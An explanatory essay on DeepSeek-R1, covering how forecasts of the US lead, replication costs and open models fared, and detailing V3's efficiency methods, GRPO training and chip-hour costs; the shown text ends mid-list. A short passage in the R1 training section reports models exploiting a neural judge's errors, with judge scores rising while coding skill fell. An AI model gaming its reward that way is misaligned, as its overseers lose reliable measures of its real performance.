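# DeepSeek-R1 and the revision of AI forecasts about US leads and the cost of replication

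## What DeepSeek-R1 was and how leads and costs are measured

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, it scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model the American company OpenAI was selling at the time. DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price, and anyone could download R1 and run it on their own machines.

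The release upset a common view of where AI was going. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the conventional wisdom before R1 held that the United States had a decisive advantage, partly because its companies could afford enormous computing budgets. US export controls on advanced chips were supposed to preserve that advantage. A week after the release, the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, fell 17% as nervous investors sold.

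Many forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI had assumed that the frontier (the most capable models publicly available at a given date) would stay expensive, American and closed. How much R1 should have changed those forecasts depends on what people mean by "ahead" and "cheap". There are at least two ways to measure each, and the choice can change the estimated lead by a factor of two and the estimated cost by a factor of twenty or more.

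### The company and the model

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to predict market trends. Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 and started DeepSeek in 2023, according to Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*. High-Flyer funded the company, so the laboratory had both money and hardware. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model it had released the month before.

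A language model is in practice a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. R1 has 671 billion. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term in much the same way in its glossary. The training data and code may stay private, and DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, although its announcement used the looser phrase "fully open-source". Users of a closed model such as o1 send their questions to the company's servers, and the company can deny or withdraw their access.

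Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length, in a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer. This takes more computing time per question than answering immediately, and it helps most on problems with many steps. OpenAI began this line of development with o1-preview in September 2024.

DeepSeek gave R1 much of its skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the score of a first version, R1-Zero, on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The method suits tasks with checkable answers, because it is much harder to write a dependable reward for tasks such as writing a good essay.

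Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1, and used them to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These models range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Distillation helps developers who are behind more than the leader because it requires an existing stronger model.

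### Licence, price and scores

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use, and invited people in its announcement to "distill & commercialize freely". DeepSeek also let customers of its paid service train other models on the answers they received. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, by September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, more than any other open-weight model there.

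AI developers sell access to their models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 ($0.14 for text already cached on its servers) and $2.19 per million output tokens. The research group Epoch AI noted in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times as much, and attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very thin one. If that is right, the price gap is weak evidence of how much more efficient R1 was to run, and even weaker evidence of what it cost to make.

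DeepSeek's researchers compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. Four of the tests give a fair idea of the result:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for US high-school students | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (a rating, as in chess) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
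| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |

These differences are small, except on the science questions. The widest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but copied o1's scores from official reports because its staff had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. The two models' scores therefore come from different test set-ups. Epoch AI counted o1 ahead on six of the eleven measures with scores for both models, and expected o1 to be somewhat better overall because companies tend to publish results that flatter them. The eleven measures include Codeforces twice, as a rating and as a percentile, and counting it once leaves the models level at five each. Some outside evidence was consistent with DeepSeek's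 table. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025, in the ranking that corrects for style. "On par with o1" was a reasonable description of R1 for mathematics and contest programming, but generous for factual knowledge.

### Lead, cost and openness

Anyone who writes a scenario about advanced AI has to assume how long the leader stays ahead, what it costs others to catch up, and who releases capable open models. Writers often leave one or more of these assumptions unstated. The three can change independently, though it is easy to treat them as a single scale from "America far ahead" to "everybody has it".

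Suppose a company in California spends $1 billion on a model that can run a small business unaided. Twelve months later, a rival in Shenzhen builds an equally capable model, also for $1 billion, and does not release the weights.

- Suppose the rival learns from published research and pays only $100 million, but still needs twelve months because it has to wait for chips. Catching up is now ten times cheaper, and the lead has not changed at all.
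- Suppose it gets there in three months by spending $2 billion on several attempts in parallel. The lead has shrunk by three quarters while catching up has become dearer.
- Suppose it takes the original twelve months and $1 billion, and then posts the weights online. Every organisation with enough chips now has the capability, for the price of running it.

The Californian company could also have published its own weights on the first day. American leadership would then have coincided with open models, a combination the single scale cannot represent.

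Each assumption matters for a different reason. A long lead gives a company or a government time to slow down for safety work, or to negotiate, before a rival catches up. The cost of catching up limits how many organisations can do so. Open release affects whether anyone can restrict access later, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

The US lead, the cost of replication and the progress of open models affect one another. For example, an open release gives every follower a free teacher model for distillation, as the six small models released with R1 showed. But the link is loose enough that a forecaster could have been right about the American lead in January 2025 and badly wrong about open models. This was hard to see because R1 seemed to bear on all three questions at once. It came out within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, its reported training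 cost was low, and its weights were public. Many people therefore drew one broad conclusion, although the evidence called for a separate conclusion on each question, some stronger than others.

### What a training cost covers

Replication cost is what a follower must spend to reach a capability that someone else has already shown. Developers rarely publish it. If they publish any cost, it is usually the final-run cost, which covers only the computing time used in the last, successful training run. Programme cost is everything a developer spends to be able to make the model, including chips, failed runs, experiments, data and staff.

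The programme cost can be far higher than the final-run cost. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 chips for $30 million, pays its staff $15 million over a year and spends $5 million on data. Most of the year is spent on experiments, some of which fail. The final run then uses all the chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumes in its papers, those million chip-hours give a final-run cost of $2 million. The programme cost is $50 million, 25 times as much. This ratio is overstated, however, because it charges the full price of the chips to this model even though they will also be used for the next one.

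The final-run cost is roughly what someone who already has the recipe, the engineers and a cluster to rent would pay to repeat the run. The programme cost is closer to the budget a newcomer would need. A follower's replication cost should lie somewhere between the two, because a follower can use published methods to avoid some of the failed experiments but still has to hire staff.

Much of the confusion over R1 came from mixing these up. The $5.576 million that many commentators attached to R1 was the cost of the final training run for V3, the model it was built on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this sum excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Other developers have since tried to give a fuller account. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an American open model, gives the calendar time the work took, which it considers more representative than a single dollar figure.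 It notes that reinforcement learning in particular took repeated experiments to find good settings, which the hours spent on the main training run do not include.

### How long a lead is

Saying that Chinese AI is "six months behind" could mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level.

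Suppose a leader scores 60 on a test in July 2030 and 70 in January 2031, when its follower scores 60. The backward-looking lag is six months, because the leader scored 60 six months earlier. If the follower gains ten points a year, it will reach 70 in January 2032, so the forward-looking lag is twelve months. The two lags would be equal if the follower matched the leader's pace of ten points every six months, and the forward-looking lag would be shorter than six months if the follower moved faster.

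Most published estimates are of the backward-looking lag because it is a matter of record. People planning for the future generally want the forward-looking lag, but that is a forecast and depends on uncertain assumptions about future chips, money and talent.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, uses R1 as its worked example. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass certain scores on several benchmarks. R1 passed some of the same scores on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. This gap is the backward-looking lag as of January 2025 and the forward-looking lag as of September 2024, when nobody could have known it. The lag also depends on the score chosen. It is about five weeks on a test where only the December version of o1 had reached R1's score.

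The two lags can differ widely. In July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the best Chinese model was about five months behind on the backward-looking measure. The forward-looking estimates, for reaching the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, ranged from about eight and a half to eleven months, depending on whose trend one extends. All of these estimates count from launch dates, but companies use their models internally before launch. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Counting from the earlier date adds six weeks to any estimate of how long a follower needs to match it.

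## What forecasters assumed before January 2025

Many people who wrote about AI before R1 assumed that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that open models would struggle to keep up with closed ones. Fewer asked what it cost to copy a frontier model, though the research on that question was more careful than most estimates of the US lead.

### How far behind China seemed

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) responded to the political argument that regulating American AI companies would let China pull ahead. They wrote that China trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

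Much of their evidence concerned Chinese models that had disappointed. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples, and users later found that it struggled with basic mathematics. Reliance on foreign chips was another weakness. Toner and colleagues found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Censorship also forced developers to make their models more cautious, and so less useful.

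The article compared Chinese developers to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. The comparison is a good argument that China was unlikely to take the lead, but a weaker one for a lag of years, because a rider in a slipstream can be very close behind.

Ding was more exact in an Asterisk interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, saying that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 on various benchmarks about one and a half to two years after its release. That is a backward-looking lag for a single model. The "two or three years" in Foreign Affairs could be either kind of lag, and it was based on researchers' impressions.

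Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, reversed his view of the US lead over China during 2024. In May he said the United States was "two or three years" ahead, "which in my world is an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). In November he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind (Mao and Patel 2024, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*). He had expected the chip controls to hold China back, and thought they had "worked for a while", but Chinese firms now seemed to have enough chips. He was more guarded in a Bloomberg interview, saying he thought China had caught up or was "very close behind", and he named Alibaba's Qwen as one of the models that had surprised him (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*).

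One prominent believer in a long American lead had abandoned that view two months before R1. But he gave no method for either estimate, and such a large change in six months suggests that neither was very reliable.

Some people dismissed China altogether. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a forum post written after R1, collected examples, including a remark by the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Leahy replied in the comments that the remark was two years old and had described the race as it then stood. Other commenters objected that several of the quotations were about whether China wanted to race towards human-level AI, and that Chinese laboratories could follow closely without that aim. The objection is fair, because R1 gave strong evidence of a Chinese company's abilities but little evidence of what the Chinese government wanted.

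### Why secrecy was supposed to widen the gaps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It ran to 165 pages, and Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, recommended it as a synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying to each other. Aschenbrenner thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities, by about 2027. He also thought the leaders would pull away from everyone else on the way there. The argument is spread over two chapters, *From GPT-4 to AGI* and *Lock Down the Labs*, and goes roughly like this:

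1. Better methods matter about as much as more computing power. They cut the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, every year.
2. Until about 2022, laboratories published their methods. Anyone with enough money could follow the recipe, which is why open models were "pretty good" in 2024.
3. The leading laboratories then stopped publishing, and universities were contributing little to progress at the frontier.
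4. The published recipe was about to run out. It consisted of training ever larger models on text from the internet, and Meta had already used more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. A large public archive of the web held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Developers can reuse text, but the benefit fades to nothing after about 16 repetitions.
5. Progress would therefore depend on new methods, such as reinforcement learning and artificially generated training data. The laboratories that found them would keep them secret, and everyone else would be stuck.

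Aschenbrenner concluded that the gaps between laboratories and between countries would widen, and that open models would fall further behind closed ones. He expected the best American laboratories to have an advantage worth 10 or 100 times as much computing power. These figures follow if new methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year. At that rate, a follower who learns none of them needs about 10 times the leader's computing power after two years and about 100 times after four.

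Chips played a fairly small part in the argument. Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, an increase that one year of progress in methods would offset. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip gave two to three times less performance for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thought China could accept that disadvantage and could also build power stations much faster than the United States. Chinese models were then "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs". Yi-Large, one of the better ones, had reached the level of GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release.

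*Situational Awareness* predicted that American laboratories would be years ahead of China if they protected their secrets, but that China would otherwise steal their methods and catch up. Aschenbrenner expected important leaks within 12 to 24 months because security was so poor. A strong Chinese model in January 2025 therefore does not by itself refute the forecast. Aschenbrenner also wrote that open source would "have a much harder time competing". In practice, the possibility of theft does not protect that forecast in the same way, because a government that stole a valuable secret would be unlikely to publish it.

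In a written statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Schmidt reported that supporters of closed models expected them to surpass open models within two to three years because of their greater resources.

The last step of Aschenbrenner's argument is weak because a secret can be lost without a leak if someone else has the same idea. Laboratories all over the world knew that text was running out and that reinforcement learning was an obvious thing to try. Aschenbrenner himself suggested that "a small amount of RL" might teach a model to correct its own errors and work through long problems. This was a good guess about reasoning models, which arrived three months later. But if a small amount is enough, the method is unlikely to provide an advantage that lasts years. OpenAI kept its training method for o1 secret, as the argument predicted, but DeepSeek published its own method four months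 after o1-preview.

Aschenbrenner also worried that American openness would help China. In 2024, Chinese companies seemed to be borrowing from American open releases. The Yi-34B model, for instance, used essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Forecasts did not anticipate that a Chinese company would give its best model away, and one commenter on the forum post about China recalled that people had expected something more like a secret Manhattan Project.

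### What it cost to copy GPT-3

The most detailed evidence on replication concerned an earlier generation of models. Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced how other organisations obtained a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May 2020 while keeping its weights private. Cottier counted 13 GPT-3-like models by September 2022, including GPT-3, and wrote case studies of nine language models, two of them clearly weaker than GPT-3.

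DeepMind was the quickest, finishing a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out, although it did not publish the paper for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication, came out after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks, and OPT-175B only just qualified. Researchers could apply to download its weights. Two large Chinese models, from Inspur and Baidu, came out after 17 and 19 months, which fits Ding's estimate. Cottier judged them similar to GPT-3 mainly from the computing power used to train them.

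Cottier then estimated what the original and the copy had cost:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals, and they are wide. The second row is closer to the cost of a whole programme but still leaves out salaries and data. It also assumes that a project uses about three times as much computing in total as in its final run, a rule of thumb Cottier based on intuition and one expert's opinion.

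Copying GPT-3 cost about a seventh as much as making it, mostly because the copy came later. Meta used a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used, and other companies had released software for training very large models. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that a smaller model trained on more text could do as well for less money, which Cottier estimated would cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by another factor of three.

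A larger budget could also partly make up for less skill. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and equipment to replicate GPT-3 in 2022. With $10 million, a team could make more mistakes and still succeed, and about four people with two years' collective experience of training fairly large models would have been enough.

Cottier concluded that computing power was the main obstacle for developers trying to replicate leading models, followed by expertise, and expected future frontier models to be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3. As far as Cottier could tell, every organisation that had replicated GPT-3 was an AI company with more than $10 million or was working with one. DeepSeek, which had thousands of chips and the backing of a hedge fund, easily fits this description, so its success did not show that small outsiders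 could now build frontier models.

Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had never published its papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers, but in Cottier's view it didn't know how useful such a model would be until OpenAI announced GPT-3. On this account, showing that something works gives away much of the secret. The six-month figure is a guess, but it is much shorter than the years that Aschenbrenner expected to gain from secrecy.

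### Cheaper to copy, dearer to lead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described how the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls as chips and training methods improve. They distinguished an access effect, in which more organisations can afford that level, from a performance effect, in which every organisation, including the leader, gets more from its existing budget.

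Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each model and a follower spends $10 million. At first, only the leader can afford a model that writes reliable software. When training becomes ten times more efficient, the follower can build that model for $10 million. But the leader's $100 million now buys a model that would have cost $1 billion before, and the leader is the first to find out what such a model can do. If efficiency triples every year and the ratio between the budgets stays the same, the follower remains about two years behind.

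This example explains how a lead can survive while copying becomes cheap, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the follower gets the same efficiency gains as the leader at the same time. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the lag grows, as Aschenbrenner expected, but it shrinks if a shortage of chips pushes the follower to find better methods. The second is that the extra spending buys something useful. A leader who spends ten times as much for a barely noticeable improvement has little practical advantage.

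Leading AI companies were planning to spend more. Epoch AI's *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Many people concluded from such projections that only a few very rich companies could keep competing. That may be right at the frontier, but the projection does not cover the cost of matching existing frontier models. At that growth rate, if a frontier run cost $100 million in 2024, one in 2026 would cost nearly $600 million. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by two-thirds each year over the same period, matching the 2024 model in 2026 would cost about $11 million.

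Under this forecasting model, a cheap follower was therefore to be expected eventually, but not within four months. If costs fell threefold a year, the cost of matching o1-preview should have fallen by only about a third in that time. Whether R1 beat the trend depends on what the two models cost to make, and OpenAI has never published the cost of o1-preview.

### Those who expected open models to keep up

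By late 2024 there was already some evidence against a widening gap. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about one year behind the best closed ones. A later forum essay, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"*, used this estimate to argue that Aschenbrenner's prediction was not holding up well. But the estimate only covered the period up to 2024, and a steady one-year lag until then is compatible with a prediction that the gap was about to widen. It also covered open models from any country, including Meta's, which were among the strongest, so it did not measure China's lag separately.

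The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, went further in October 2024. It predicted that within twelve months an "open-source alternative" to o1 would beat the original "across a range of reasoning benchmarks", as worded in the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead*. This was a bold forecast, since OpenAI had launched o1-preview only a month before, and it went against the idea that new methods would stay out of reach. The wording leaves unclear how many benchmarks make a range, whether a model with public weights and private training data counts as open source, and whether the rival has to beat o1-preview or the stronger version that OpenAI released in December. The prediction also names no country, so an American model could have fulfilled it.

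### DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024

DeepSeek released V3, the model underneath R1, in the last week of December 2024. On a composite of benchmarks that SemiAnalysis compiled for *Are Open Models Catching Up*, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. GPT-4o had come out in May, so an open Chinese model was about seven months behind it. V3's technical report gave the training cost of $5.576 million that became famous a month later. Forecasters could have started revising their forecasts about China, openness or cost when V3 came out.

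Few people seem to have done so. A commenter on the forum post about China thought that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3, and that people could have spoken up more about its progress in the weeks before R1. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the timing of the market's reaction, since the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares came only in late January.

The delay was understandable. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI had built GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than much smarter, so open models had been catching up with a frontier that was barely advancing. OpenAI had focused on reasoning to make its models smarter, and o1 appeared to have opened a new gap. An observer in December could think that DeepSeek had caught up with the older kind of model just as the frontier shifted to reasoning models.

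## What DeepSeek-R1 cost to build and to copy

Adding reasoning was the cheap part of building R1, although in December 2024 reasoning models had seemed to put the frontier out of reach again. By DeepSeek's account, the final training run for V3, the base model, used about $5.6 million of computing time, and turning V3 into R1 used about $294,000 more. V3 therefore accounted for about 95% of the total. Epoch AI judged that having such a good, cheap base model was also most of the difficulty.

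### How V3 saved computing

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter in use for each token of text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a model of its kind. The company saved computing time by using fewer parameters for each token and making each operation faster.

In a conventional "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts. Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the top eight. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same size would have needed 18 times as many, but it would also have been better, so the true saving in computing is smaller.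 Epoch AI offers a more useful comparison with Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model that took about twice as much computing to train as V3 and scored well below it, although V3 also benefited from other, newer methods.

A router that sends most tokens to a few experts can waste the saving, because the chips holding those experts are overloaded while the rest sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek mostly relied on adding an adjustment to each expert's score that affected only the choice of the top eight. After each training step, the software lowered the adjustment by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by the same amount for underused ones.

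The experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China to comply with export controls. Epoch AI calculated that, on pessimistic assumptions, one of the transfers alone would have taken 11 days, and all of them together could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and transfer data at the same time. Even then, Epoch AI estimated that the chips reached only about 23% of their theoretical speed. If anything, Epoch AI was puzzled that V3 had cost so much.

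Multi-head latent attention saves memory. As a model writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the chips must store a record of every earlier token. With V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses them into 576 numbers and reconstructs the rest when needed. For a chain of thought of 30,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the record shrinks from about 120 gigabytes, which would not fit on one H800, to about 2 gigabytes. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the usual figure for the saving, up to 93.3%, but the percentage depends on the older design used for comparison.

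The compression requires extra arithmetic, which becomes noticeable in conversations longer than about 5,000 tokens. Compression helps most when people are using the model, but it should also have made R1 cheaper to train, because the model generates millions of long answers during reinforcement learning.

The third saving came from 8-bit training. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in 16 or 32 bits. With 8 bits, a chip can in theory calculate twice as fast as with 16, and the numbers take half the memory. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, which causes serious rounding errors. The format also covers a limited range. If a few numbers in a large table are far bigger than the rest, scaling the table to fit them can make the smallest numbers lose precision or round to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, so that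 an outlier affected only its own group. It also kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in 16-bit versions.

Most of this was not new in December 2024. DeepSeek had introduced its attention method with V2 in mid-2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) noted in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading American laboratories had been using 8-bit training for some time. They also expected those laboratories to copy almost immediately any improvement DeepSeek published.

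### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first reasoning version, directly from V3-Base, the form of V3 trained only to predict text. Developers usually start by training such a model on worked examples. DeepSeek's researchers skipped this step because they suspected human examples would limit the methods the model could find.

They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes 16 answers to the same question, a program gives each answer a reward *r*, and the training procedure compares each reward with the others in the group:

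*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r₁* … *r₁₆*) ÷ (standard deviation of *r₁* … *r₁₆*)

*Aᵢ*, the "advantage" of answer *i*, is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean, so rare successes and rare failures have the most influence on training. Suppose four of the 16 answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. If 15 answers are right, each has an advantage of only about 0.26, while the single wrong answer has one of about −3.87.

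Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. More exactly, it adjusts the model to increase the average of this quantity over the group:

min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *Aᵢ*) − β*D*

Here *ρᵢ* is the probability that the model would now write answer *i*, divided by the probability at the time it wrote that answer. Once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, the clip removes the reward for making it likelier still, which limits how much one lucky group can change the model. DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit, because a tight one can discard much of the training signal. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The small weight β, set to 0.001, discourages large moves.

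The main alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. This is hard for long answers, which may reverse themselves halfway through. GRPO uses the group average instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO on its default settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's advantage was mostly lower cost.

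The rewards followed simple rules. Programming problems, unlike mathematics problems, have no single answer to match, so a program ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. If all 16 answers use the markers, the second reward raises every score equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning because models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes in long training runs.

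R1-Zero began checking its own work during training, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that the base model helped, because V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

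Under the formula, if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. This will often happen with a weak model. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME mathematics competition. It worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Size is not the whole explanation, because Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on the competition after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its standard version.

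### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was poor at general writing. DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and used R1-Zero to produce some of the training material:

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
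| Dev1 | Trained V3-Base on thousands of cleaned-up solutions, many from R1-Zero | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Repeated the reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Trained V3-Base on about 800,000 examples, mostly correct solutions from the previous stage | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

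The later training stages added less than two points to R1-Zero's competition score, and R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on graduate-level science questions, 75.8% to 71.5%. The later stages mainly produced a model whose output people could read and that they would want to use.

For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek used neural networks as judges, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. In one experiment, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell.

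### Adding up the chip-hours

V3 needed 2.664 million chip-hours for its main training, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 for final adjustments. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

Epoch AI checked V3's reported training cost against the model's size and the amount of training text, and found it, if anything, high for a model of this design. Many people had thought it was too low to be true. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek ran its own cluster. At $3, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

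DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought it had left the figure out on purpose, because it would have shown that the company had more chips than its story suggested. DeepSeek published the figure that September, with the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*:

| Stage | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
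| Creating training examples | not broken down | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The paper gives the number of chips as "64*8", meaning 64 machines with eight chips each. Some reports misprinted this as 648, which does not fit the chip-hours in the table.

The Scientific American article's subheading said DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000, but the article explains that this was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The two runs together cost about $5.9 million.

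Epoch AI had estimated in January that R1 added about $1 million in costs, which was right to within a factor of about three and a half, partly by luck. It had assumed 65,536 answers per training step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this was its most uncertain number. The actual number was 512. R1-Zero generated about 5 million answers in all, roughly a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed, but each one took about 20 times as much chip time. Longer answers may explain some of that difference, and chips sitting idle until the longest answers finished may explain more. The check does not confirm the $294,000 precisely, but it gives no reason to think that DeepSeek understated the cost, since the reported chip time was ample for the training described.

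The more important question is what these sums leave out. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged when it published it. The figure for R1 covers only the three items in the table, but the R1 paper describes a good deal of other work:

- trial runs on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips
- the unsuccessful attempts with small models
- an attempt to reward individual steps of reasoning, and another to search through possible solutions as chess programs do, neither of which worked well enough
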